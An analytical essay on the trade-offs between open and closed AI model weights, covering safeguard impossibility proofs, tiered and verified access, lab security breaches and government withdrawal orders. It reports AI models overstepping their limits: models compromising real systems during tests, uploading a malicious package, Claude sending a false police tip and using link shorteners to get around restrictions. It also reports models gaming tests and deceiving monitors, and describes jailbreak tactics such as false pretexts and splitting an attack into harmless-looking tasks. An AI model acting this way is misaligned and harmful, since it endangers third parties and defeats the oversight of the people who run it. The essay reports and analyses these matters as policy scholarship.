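- **Trustworthy defenders.** Alexander himself says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. If the closed models are unreliable too, a stronger one may be no help, and it was a closed model that broke into Hugging Face.
- **A warning.** A company that sees alarming behaviour in its own model has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and researchers disagree about which behaviour would be alarming enough to act on.
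- **Permission.** Someone would have to decide that a closed system may attack or shut down a rogue model on other people's computers, possibly in another country. Even during the Hugging Face attack, closed models refused to help the victim defend itself.
- **Time.** A rule against publishing dangerous models would have to cover every country that can train them. Governments would have to agree on it within the lag, and treaties normally take years.

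If some developers manage to align their models, they would still be better placed than if nobody had, because their models could compete with the dangerous ones and help catch them. This is a good reason to work on the safety of closed models even as open ones spread. But aligned models can help in this way only if the people who control the strongest models are willing to use them for defence, and to start before an open model has caused serious harm.

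Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing comes closest to filling these gaps, since it covers alignment as well as misuse and applies to both open and closed models. Testing before release could stop a dangerous model from spreading if the tests caught the problem. But the proposal offers no way to contain a dangerous model that passed the tests, or one whose owner changed it afterwards.

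## Public access, verified access and public weights

Amodei's testing proposal covers closed models as well as open ones. It needs to, because attackers can still use a closed model that is available to anyone through a website. The developer can filter content, ban users and shut the model off, but most of these measures help only if it can tell attackers from honest customers, and the two often make identical requests.

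Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. When they told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, it declined. When they said they suspected a coworker of trying to make them unhappy and asked what to expect, it described several tactics, with examples of how each might sound. A bully could get these tactics by sending the second message. Similarly, a hospital's engineer and a ransomware gang may both ask how someone could exploit a flaw in the hospital's software.

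### A floor under the attacker's chances

Wu, Zhu, Zhang and Yu (2026) prove in *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* that useful capability, reliable safety and open access cannot coexist when a safeguard relies on evidence an attacker can copy. A safeguard has to decide whether to answer before anyone knows how the person will use the answer. It can go by the wording of the request, the stated reason and the earlier conversation, but an attacker can imitate all of these.

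A simplified case with a single dual-use request shows where the difficulty comes from:

1. An honest professional sends the request, and the service answers with probability q.
2. An attacker sends the same words, after the same kind of conversation.
3. The service has no way to tell the two apart, so it answers the attacker with probability q as well.
4. An answer that is useful to the professional gives the attacker real help with probability ρ (rho).

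The attacker therefore gets real help with probability ρ × q. Let Γ(q) (gamma) stand for the lowest chance of helping the attacker that any safeguard of this kind can reach while still answering the professional with probability q. Then:

Γ(q) ≥ ρq > 0

The floor is above zero whenever the service sometimes answers and its answers sometimes help attackers. If q is 0.9 and ρ is 0.5, the floor is 0.45. A better filter can't lower it, because the two requests are identical and the filter has no other information.

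This floor also applies to only one attempt. If the service refused at random and each answer had an independent chance of helping, an attacker who asked three times would get help about 83% of the time.

### What a credential changes

Wu and colleagues propose solving this with a trusted credential, which gives the safeguard information that is hard to copy and predicts what the person will do with the answer. A passport meets only the first condition, since many criminals have one. Proof that somebody works on a hospital's security team is better.

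Suppose the service answers 90% of dual-use requests from verified users and 10% from everybody else, and that 5% of attackers obtain a credential by theft or deceit. Attackers then get an answer 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of the time. With the same invented value of 0.5 for ρ, they get real help 7% of the time. The table compares this with other arrangements, using the same ρ.

| Arrangement | Chance that an honest professional gets an answer | Chance that an attacker gets real help |
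|---|---|---|
| Open service that answers most dual-use requests | 90% | 45% |
| Open service that refuses most of them | 10% | 5% |
| Verified access | 90% if verified, 10% if not | 7% |
| Public weights with the refusals removed | 100% | 50% |

The first and last rows should worry closed developers. If a company answers nearly everyone, keeping the weights secret reduces the attacker's chance only from 50% to 45%. The real gap is somewhat wider, since the company can't ban an attacker who has the weights. But most of the protection in this example comes from refusing requests or checking who sends them, and closed weights matter mainly because they make both possible.

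Verification doesn't remove the floor either, unless no attacker can ever obtain a credential and the service refuses every dual-use request from people without one.

### Answers that help only defenders

A developer could also try to lower ρ by giving answers that help defenders but not attackers. Mattsson and colleagues studied whether this is possible, using games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both players have limited computing power and get the same advice from a much stronger AI. In almost all such games, an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can work out the best attack comparatively easily. An AI that always gives defenders enough information to play perfectly therefore gives attackers enough too, unless it can identify who is asking.

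Defenders can do better when the AI's help is less than perfect. In one of the paper's examples, there are four equally likely situations. If both players know the situation, the defender wins in two of them and the attacker in the other two, so each side wins half the time, just as when neither player knows. But if the AI announces the situation only when that favours the defender, the defender wins three times in four.

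This suggests that a model could do some good by explaining how to fix a flaw without explaining how to exploit it. That is difficult in practice because information that helps defenders often helps attackers too. For example, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox from Mozilla's published fixes.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on dual-use requests and concluded that giving high-level answers without operational detail is not a reliable safety strategy. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that safeguards did little to stop novices from getting help with computer-based dual-use biology. It also observed that refusals often work less well than plausible but wrong answers, since a refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere. But a public service can't give wrong answers only to attackers, so applying this approach to Γ would lower both ρ and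 the service's value to vaccine researchers.

Detectors inside the model have the same difficulty. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes detectors that read the internal signals of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They blocked more than 95% of a selected set of attacks, but also 60% to 68% of the prompts in XSTest, a test for models that refuse too readily. Given a harmful request and a harmless one that looked much the same, the detectors ranked the harmful one higher only 59% to 69% of the time across the full set of pairs. Guessing would score 50%.

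### How far the proof reaches

In the trilemma of Wu and colleagues, "open" means that anyone may use the service, which is close to what Sutskever meant in his email. Their proof would hold even if no one had ever published a model's weights, so it doesn't show that open-weight models can't be safe. It bears on weights indirectly, because a developer that publishes them can't check users' credentials.

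It also covers only dual-use requests. When somebody asks for help with a contract or a poem, ρ is practically zero, and so is the floor. Most requests to these models are like this, which is why a public service can be both useful and fairly safe.

Imitating a legitimate user may also take effort. A service can ask follow-up questions that a real victim or engineer would answer easily, or consider how someone has used it over several months. Mattsson and colleagues point out that attackers may make up experiences or behave well for a while to get better advice, so the value of such evidence depends on what the service can verify and how hard the evidence is to fake.

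Finally, a floor above zero can be low enough to accept. In the invented example of ten attempted attacks a year, each of which would kill 10,000 people if successful, suppose real help raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5%. A 45% chance of getting that help adds 1,800 expected deaths a year, and a 7% chance adds 280. If the help only polished a phishing email, few people would want to refuse 90% of honest requests to prevent it.

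People may confuse this result with the "defense trilemma" of Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), which is about filters that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. *The Defense Trilemma* gives a computer-checked proof that no such filter can simultaneously treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe.

To see why, suppose prompts are arranged so that each is very slightly more dangerous than the one before. The filter doesn't change prompts below the danger line. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it can't suddenly change the prompt exactly on the line, so that prompt also gets through. If danger rises steeply enough beyond the line, some prompts that are clearly over it get through as well.

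A filter can avoid this result by blocking prompts instead of rewriting them, as most commercial filters do. Blocking doesn't help with the problem Wu and colleagues describe, where the attacker sends an ordinary request and the filter would have to block honest users too.

### One model under two sets of rules

Anthropic has sold the same model under two access rules since June. In November, its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described Fable and Mythos as one underlying model, with strong safeguards in Fable so that everyone can use it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that separate programs called classifiers block Fable from writing attack code, testing systems by trying to break in, and doing most biology research. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests.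 Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards for that work.

In the proof's terms, Anthropic gives up useful capability on dual-use requests in Fable and open access in Mythos. It can offer both models because it holds the weights.

The public version's record so far is mixed. According to Axios, Anthropic first restricted its Mythos models to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough, then released Fable 5 to the public less than three months later. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, meaning a general method of getting past the safeguards. Anthropic called breaking its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

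Two days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to supply code that exploited one. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide for 19 days. It then brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, which it says blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

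The episode supports both sides. People who found the right wording still got some help from a closed model with a public service, as the proof predicts for at least some requests. But Anthropic could withdraw the model and repair it, which Z.ai couldn't have done with GLM-5.3.

Anthropic has since loosened the filters, cutting Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that's right, many of the blocked requests were always distinguishable from dangerous ones, and no theorem required blocking them. Better classifiers can let through more requests like these, but they can't separate requests that an expert and an attacker would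 word identically. For virology, Anthropic chose to refuse the public altogether.

### Between closed and public

There are several arrangements between a public website and a public download. According to Toh and Jain, earlier researchers had already rejected the choice between open and closed. Solaiman described a gradient of release, and Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which people use a model through an interface that the developer controls. The main options, from most to least control, are roughly these:

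| Arrangement | Who can use the dangerous abilities | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Verified users | Those who pass a check | Monitor, ban, update and withdraw, and trace misuse to a known customer |
| Open service | Anyone who gets past the filters | Monitor, ban, update and withdraw |
| Modules for vetted users | Vetted users, while everyone else gets a model without the dangerous part | Everything for the full model, very little for a reduced model it has published |
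| Weights for approved institutions | The institutions, and anyone they leak to | Enforce contracts |
| Delayed release of weights | A few defenders at first, then everybody | Everything until the release date, then very little |
| Public weights | Anyone with the hardware | Stop distributing new copies |

Modules are the most interesting of these for supporters of open weights. If a developer can train a model with its virology in a removable part, it can publish the rest for anyone to run and change, and offer the complete model through its own service to vetted laboratories, such as those doing vaccine research. This has an advantage over classifiers because a jailbreak can't unlock a part that isn't there, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on a leading model.

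Giving the weights to approved institutions suits researchers who need to look inside a model, which they can't do through a hosted service. But the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each institution had an independent 1% chance a year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 18% with 20 institutions and 87% with 200. After one leak, the model is effectively public. Weights that people can run but not read would reduce this risk, but researchers couldn't use them to look inside the model.

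Delay is the easiest arrangement to set up, since it requires only a date. It suits hacking risks better than biological ones, because defences against biological threats take years to build. When Anthropic released Fable 5 after months of restricted access, it could still reverse the decision, and briefly had to. A developer that publishes weights after a delay cannot take them back, so it should have a reason to expect that something will have changed by then. Without such a reason, the delay that Seger and colleagues had in mind in 2023 does not make sense.

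### Sorting models into tiers

Some proposals would turn these arrangements into rules. Toh and Jain suggest three tiers. Models for learning would have open weights and allow anonymous use. Models for research and development would require more identification from users as the models became more capable, and their weights might be open or restricted. The most capable models would be available only to vetted organisations, and nobody could download their weights.

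An assessor would assign a model to a tier based on its ability, its autonomy, its intended field, and its record of use and safety. The strictest result would decide the tier, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into a lower one by calling it educational. Developers would also have to show whether the safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. A model whose safeguards failed would get the narrowest access in its tier or move up a tier.

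The strictest-result rule is simple, but it would restrict some models too much. Toh and Jain would put any system offered for operational use in fields such as aviation or critical infrastructure in the top tier. A small model that helps an airport schedule maintenance could then have restricted weights even if it were much weaker than models that anyone can download. The proposal would also come too late for models whose weights are already public. GLM-5.3 would presumably belong near the top, but no regulator can now restrict the copies on people's machines.

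Researchers can cheaply remove the safeguards of almost every open model they have tried, so nearly all of those models would fail the fine-tuning test. Requiring models to pass it could amount to a ban on open weights in the research tier, unless the regulator considered how much danger the altered model adds.

### Who checks the credentials

Toh and Jain consider whether developers, governments or independent bodies should assign the tiers, and favour independent bodies such as the national AI safety institutes. They compare an international body of this kind to the group that publishes the internet's technical standards. That comparison seems optimistic, because companies adopt internet standards so that their products will work together, while a company gains customers by putting its model in a looser tier.

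Deciding which tier a model belongs in is also separate from deciding whether a particular person may use it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed giving dual-use answers only to verified users, and suggested that this would let regulators write more targeted rules. The proposal is high-level, and verifying users is the difficult part.

At present the companies do much of the checking. Anthropic asks applicants to its cybersecurity programme for details about themselves and their organisation, a description of their security work, and a statement that they have the required security controls. This is better evidence than a sentence in a prompt, but somebody has to verify the description, and applicants could easily claim to have controls they lack. Anthropic also requires enrolled users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. That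 partly addresses the problem of a dishonest employee at an honest organisation, which checks on applicants would not catch.

A company that checks its own customers has reason to be lax, because each approval may bring revenue, and reason to be too strict, because a single scandal could bring back the export controls. It may also be able to refuse a rival or a critic. A public body would have less commercial interest, but it would be slower and more exposed to politics. Perhaps the best arrangement would be for the company to check applicants and an outside body to audit its decisions and hear appeals. As far as I know, these proposals make no one responsible for the people turned away.

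### Who gets left out

Verified access favours people who belong to recognised organisations. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to certain US organisations in September. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme now accepts independent researchers and volunteers who maintain public software, but individuals can get only "Defense" access, not "Red Team" access. A student in Nairobi who is good at finding security holes would have little to show an assessor.

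The loss is measurable. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 previously published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, so Opus 5.5 missed nearly twice as many. The public version of Opus 5.5 has safeguards on. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security in June that when only 200 organisations have such a capability, "it barely moves the needle for the industry". Anthropic had roughly that many partners at the time.

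Anthropic has found one way to reach more defenders without giving them the model directly. Business customers who haven't joined its verification programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. This is close to the selective help that Mattsson and colleagues describe, since the customer gets a list of repairs to make rather than a general-purpose hacking assistant. An attacker could presumably still misuse it by scanning somebody else's public code.

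People who are left out can turn to open models, as Hugging Face did when closed models refused to help it in July, but so can attackers who fail the check. In the invented example, verification cuts an attacker's chance of real help to 7%, but an equally capable public model raises it back to 50%. Verified access to a closed model therefore limits attackers' access to a given ability only until an open model has it too. In hacking, open models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up.

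## Dangers that closed weights leave in place or create

Verified access can provide months of protection only if the developer keeps the weights from thieves, notices when customers abuse the service, and controls what the model does on its own. The "pick two" claim, that a developer who gives up openness can have a model that is both powerful and safe, assumes the developer succeeds at all three. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret, and both had a difficult 2026.

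### Stolen secrets and stolen weights

At least four security failures at the two companies have become public. In each case, the company found no sign that anyone had taken a model's weights.

The oldest known case is from early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), executives told the staff and the board but not the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI, and they saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. The public found out more than a year later, so the list of known cases is probably incomplete.

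Someone used Mythos without permission through a contractor's development system during the model's restricted trial this year, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*, which summarises other outlets' reports.

In October the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post story, reports that Cathedral's researchers spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that their AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in a scheme that pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the scheme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to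 data to a minimum. Cathedral sells security services to the US government and benefits if the finding seems serious, while Anthropic benefits if it seems minor. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, read the findings and called them serious.

The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that on September 30 OpenAI found a recording device, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television. It had been there for about two days, according to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to intercept conversations, and the company fired him. The Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

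| Case | What the intruder reached | What the company says was safe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messaging system, 2023 | Staff discussions, with details of how OpenAI designs its technology | The systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models |
| Mythos trial, 2026 | Use of the model | Everything outside the contractor's system |
| Anthropic's business software, October 2026 | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, Slack messages, and contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners | Customers' conversations with Claude, source code and weights |
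| OpenAI's conference room, September 2026 | Possibly conversations, though the stored data is encrypted | Weights, source code and customer data, as far as OpenAI can tell |

The companies seem to guard weights better than other information, perhaps partly because weights are so large. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes. Copying a closed model of that size over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take 31 hours, and capping outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second would stretch this to more than four months. Meeting transcripts are tiny by comparison. However, slow transfers wouldn't stop an insider who can carry out a hard drive.

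Even with closed weights, stolen information can do damage. A description of how a company trains its models is valuable to a government or a rival that can afford to train its own models, though it's nearly useless to a criminal gang.

A government that stole closed weights would probably keep them, which adds one capable attacker but doesn't help amateurs. If a thief posted them online, the leak could do more harm than an ordinary open release, because the developer would not have prepared the model for public release by filtering virology out of its training data or testing how it behaves after tampering.

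Suppose each closed model has a 5% chance a year of being stolen and posted online (an invented figure). The chance is about 2.5% over the roughly six months that open models take to catch up in hacking, compared with 100% if the company publishes the weights. But if five companies run the same independent risk, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 23%. Closed weights therefore remove most of this danger at any one company, though the public's safety still depends on the most careless company with a model that strong. No outsider has a good estimate of the real chance.

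### Misuse by customers

Attackers can often get what they want from a closed model by signing up for it. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and traced it to a group probably sponsored by the Chinese state. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*, the hackers had used Claude to attack roughly 30 companies and government agencies, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. They convinced Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. A public service has difficulty defending against this sort of false claim because anyone can make it.

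Anthropic could find the campaign and describe how it worked because the requests passed through its computers. Finding such campaigns also requires surveillance of ordinary customers. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and fix ways around the safeguards, and that this has "real costs for us with customers". A hospital whose rules forbid storing patients' records elsewhere might have to use a weaker model or an open one.

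Safety measures also reduce a closed model's power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately blocks requests it considers probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around dangerous ones. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A closed developer therefore has to give up some usefulness for safety, much as the developer of an open model does, but it can adjust the balance every week.

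### Models that break rules on their own

Keeping weights secret does little to stop a model from causing harm that nobody asked for. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had compromised the real systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they look for a hidden code on a practice system. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet.

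Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Mythos 5 then uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code, an internal research model attacked outside systems, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

According to Anthropic, the models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions, and the test computers had no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. These circumstances make the incidents less alarming than they sound, but the mistaken connection doesn't fully explain them. Anthropic later found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company considers these cases more serious than the behaviour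 it described at earlier releases.

Outside testers have seen similar behavior. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others involved Mythos 5.

On October 9, Anthropic reported milder cases unrelated to hacking tests. In the best known, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form claiming that it might have information. According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly prohibit submitting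 forms. In other cases, Claude got data without paying the usual fee, or used link-shortening services to get around restrictions.

The police site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police found no sign that Claude had entered their systems or taken data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

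Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, more than ten weeks after Claude sent it, and told the police on October 7. It then switched off internet access in all its internal testing. Nobody could have done that for every copy of an open model, so keeping the weights closed did help. But a developer can only stop misbehavior it notices, and Anthropic was slow to notice this tip, which Claude had submitted through a form on a public website.

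### Models that nobody outside can use

Some people inside Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that the strongest models can be released at all. On November 24, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who see a widening gap between what the models can do and what people can control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main worries. The first is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to game its tests and get past its guardrails. The second is that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and that the most advanced ones give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

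Some of the sources want to stop training new models, while others think the problem can be fixed. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, one researcher expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The sources are anonymous, and their accounts don't show that an unreleased model has done serious damage. But there are many sources, and the companies' own incident reports support their concerns.

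Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, the most extreme form of closure. That would end misuse by customers, but the models could still be stolen or misbehave. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company already works this way to some extent. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding, generating data and tasks the model carries out on its own. A model that writes its developer's code is well placed to cause harm even if it has no customers, and outsiders have few chances to test an unreleased model.

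### The switch in someone else's hands

Because the developer of a closed model can withdraw it, a government can order the developer to do so. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the US government ordered it to end access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or elsewhere, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it ended access to both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

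According to Anthropic's statement that day, the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company later tested other models on the flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find, and many weaker models could find them too. Every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could also write the one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had supplied. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed an American model but left the same help available from a Chinese company.

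The order also took a tool away from defenders. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected partners so they could find and fix flaws. They lost it for two weeks, until the government cleared it for "certain trusted partners", as the commerce secretary put it (Fortune, 2026). Partners outside the United States had to wait longer. The public got Fable 5 back on July 1. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

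Closed weights let a developer withdraw a model, which is a safety advantage, but anyone who can give the developer orders also holds that power. A company in Brazil that builds its product on Fable depends on both Anthropic and the US Commerce Department. If it ran an open model on its own computers, neither could switch the model off. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. That would make sudden orders less likely, though customers abroad would still have no say.

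The few companies that can build leading models also gain power over everyone else. They decide who gets the strongest versions, as with Mythos, and can use unreleased ones themselves. Security expert Bruce Schneier argues in his blog post *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* that banning one model delays the problem only briefly. He cites a Prague company that matched some of Mythos's hacking abilities using a smaller model and better surrounding software.

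Schneier describes a different three-way trade-off, in which an AI system can't be fast, smart and secure at once. He objects that companies make this choice in secret and ask the public to trust them. He wants public money for open models whose origins and biases people can examine. Such models would reduce dependence, but one strong enough to replace Fable would still face the objections about removal and recall.

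### Research that needs the weights

Outsiders who can only send text to a model can't do some of the most useful safety research. They can't switch off its refusals by editing its internal signals, rehearse an attack on its safeguards, or add a layer that makes it harder to retrain. Open weights allow all of this, and because they stay the same, other researchers can repeat an experiment years later. Someone who began a study of Fable 5 on June 10 would have lost access to it two days later.

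Deeper access to closed models could replace much of this. A company could let researchers fine-tune a model freely, use a version that doesn't refuse requests, and read its internal signals, all without the weights leaving the company's computers. Researchers could also test tampering this way, because they need to alter a copy of the model but don't need to own one.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is a modest step in this direction. It lets METR investigate the summer's incidents, read transcripts from before and after them, and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. But Anthropic decided whom to invite and on what terms. A company could turn away a researcher who it thinks would embarrass it, and a student without contacts may never get an invitation.

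### Deaths now against risks later

Better access for researchers would also weaken an interesting argument for publishing dangerous models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the argument in mid-2025 in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. Anthropic had just said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, and Greenblatt asked what would happen if models like that had open weights.

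Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year compares a world where such models are public with one where they are all closed and have good safeguards against helping to make biological weapons. Most of the deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise that chance by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of 0.1 points gives 30,000 deaths, so reaching 100,000 takes about 0.33 points or some deadlier pandemics. His estimate is about eight times the increase of 12,000 that Righetti estimated for AI coaching in general. Greenblatt calls his own figure very uncertain because it depends on how many fairly competent people want to start a pandemic.

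At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open weights would have to raise world output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than closed models would, and Greenblatt doubts that they could. He would oppose publishing the weights on these grounds alone.

But Greenblatt thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI systems take control from humans, and he puts the expected deaths from takeover and other AI dangers at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. A year of deaths from open models is one sixteen-thousandth of this, so publishing would prevent more deaths than it causes if it reduced the later toll by more than that fraction. He thinks it probably would, because open weights speed up safety research outside the companies and make the public more aware of what AI can do.

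He wouldn't campaign for such releases, which he describes as a large "tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he thinks a company that went ahead without approval from an impartial body would be acting aggressively. But he thinks people who mainly fear a takeover shouldn't campaign against the releases either. He would prefer that they press companies to keep their safety promises, filter virology out of open models, and support stricter checks on orders for custom-made DNA. He thinks these checks could remove most of the risk from models at this level.

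The calculation is just as sensitive in the other direction. If publishing raised the later toll by one part in 16,000, it would double the harm instead of offsetting it. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the conclusion depends on judging whether publishing would raise or lower the toll. Greenblatt concedes that open weights may also help outsiders make AI more powerful. A commenter on the essay adds that a country like North Korea, which probably can't train a leading model, might be able to retrain a published one for its own purposes.

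The best objection is that, even if all his numbers are right, the dangerous releases may add little to safety research. Another reader saw little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's largest open models, and found that they mostly worked with versions of 8 to 32 billion weights. If so, developers could publish small models and keep the most dangerous ones closed, and the world would get most of the research at far less risk. Other research supports this, as O'Brien and colleagues, Zloczower and colleagues, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues all ran their main experiments on models with 8 billion weights or fewer. One reply is that researchers also use models of 70 billion weights and will move to larger ones as the tools improve. That is plausible, but the benefit is then only predicted, while most of the risk comes immediately.

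Greenblatt's argument has probably weakened since he wrote it. He said that publishing weights would become a bad idea once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. Closed models now do a lot of Anthropic's coding, and open models are only months behind them. His comparison also assumes that closed models have good safeguards. Where they don't, publishing adds fewer deaths than he estimated, though the closed models themselves cause some deaths.

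### Is there a third path?

Asawa and Gonzalez, who both work in universities, think the public shouldn't have to choose between unsafe open models and a few companies with enormous power. Their essay came out in June 2026, days after the order against Fable 5. In their view, companies that warn about safety may be sincere but also benefit from rules that keep out competitors. Policymakers can't easily tell sincerity from self-interest, because nearly everyone who understands the strongest models works for those companies.

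Asawa and Gonzalez propose new nonprofit institutions with enough money and computing power to work on leading models. The institutions would train researchers, advise governments and share what they learn responsibly. Governments, industry and philanthropists would fund them permanently, because otherwise they might come to need investors, as some AI companies that began with similar aims did. Trusted researchers would get "white-box" access, which lets them look inside a model, under rules that the companies don't control. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this to medicine, where a company develops a vaccine but regulators and outside scientists help decide whether it is fit to use.

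Asawa and Gonzalez don't refute any of the five premises. They accept that dangerous abilities are growing and that nobody can enforce safeguards on a model after a broad release. They don't address whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. Their plan avoids the removal and no-recall premises only because the institutions wouldn't have to publish weights. It makes knowledge and oversight more open, whereas "open" in "pick two" refers to weights. In that claim's terms, they choose powerful and safe, and try to make the choice less dangerous.

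It would help with some of the problems closure creates. Researchers would depend less on the companies' goodwill, and a government weighing an order like the one in June could ask experts who have no stake in the answer. But a business abroad would still rent its model from a company that a government can order to end the service. Every institution that held a copy of the weights would be another place to steal them from. Permanent funding from one government could also give it influence over the people who are supposed to advise it independently.

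The plan also requires a decision about what the institutions share and what they keep secret. Knowing how to train a leading model helps a regulator judge one, but it also helps anyone with enough computing power build one and publish the weights. Asawa and Gonzalez leave that decision to the companies, universities, governments and others who would have to agree on it.
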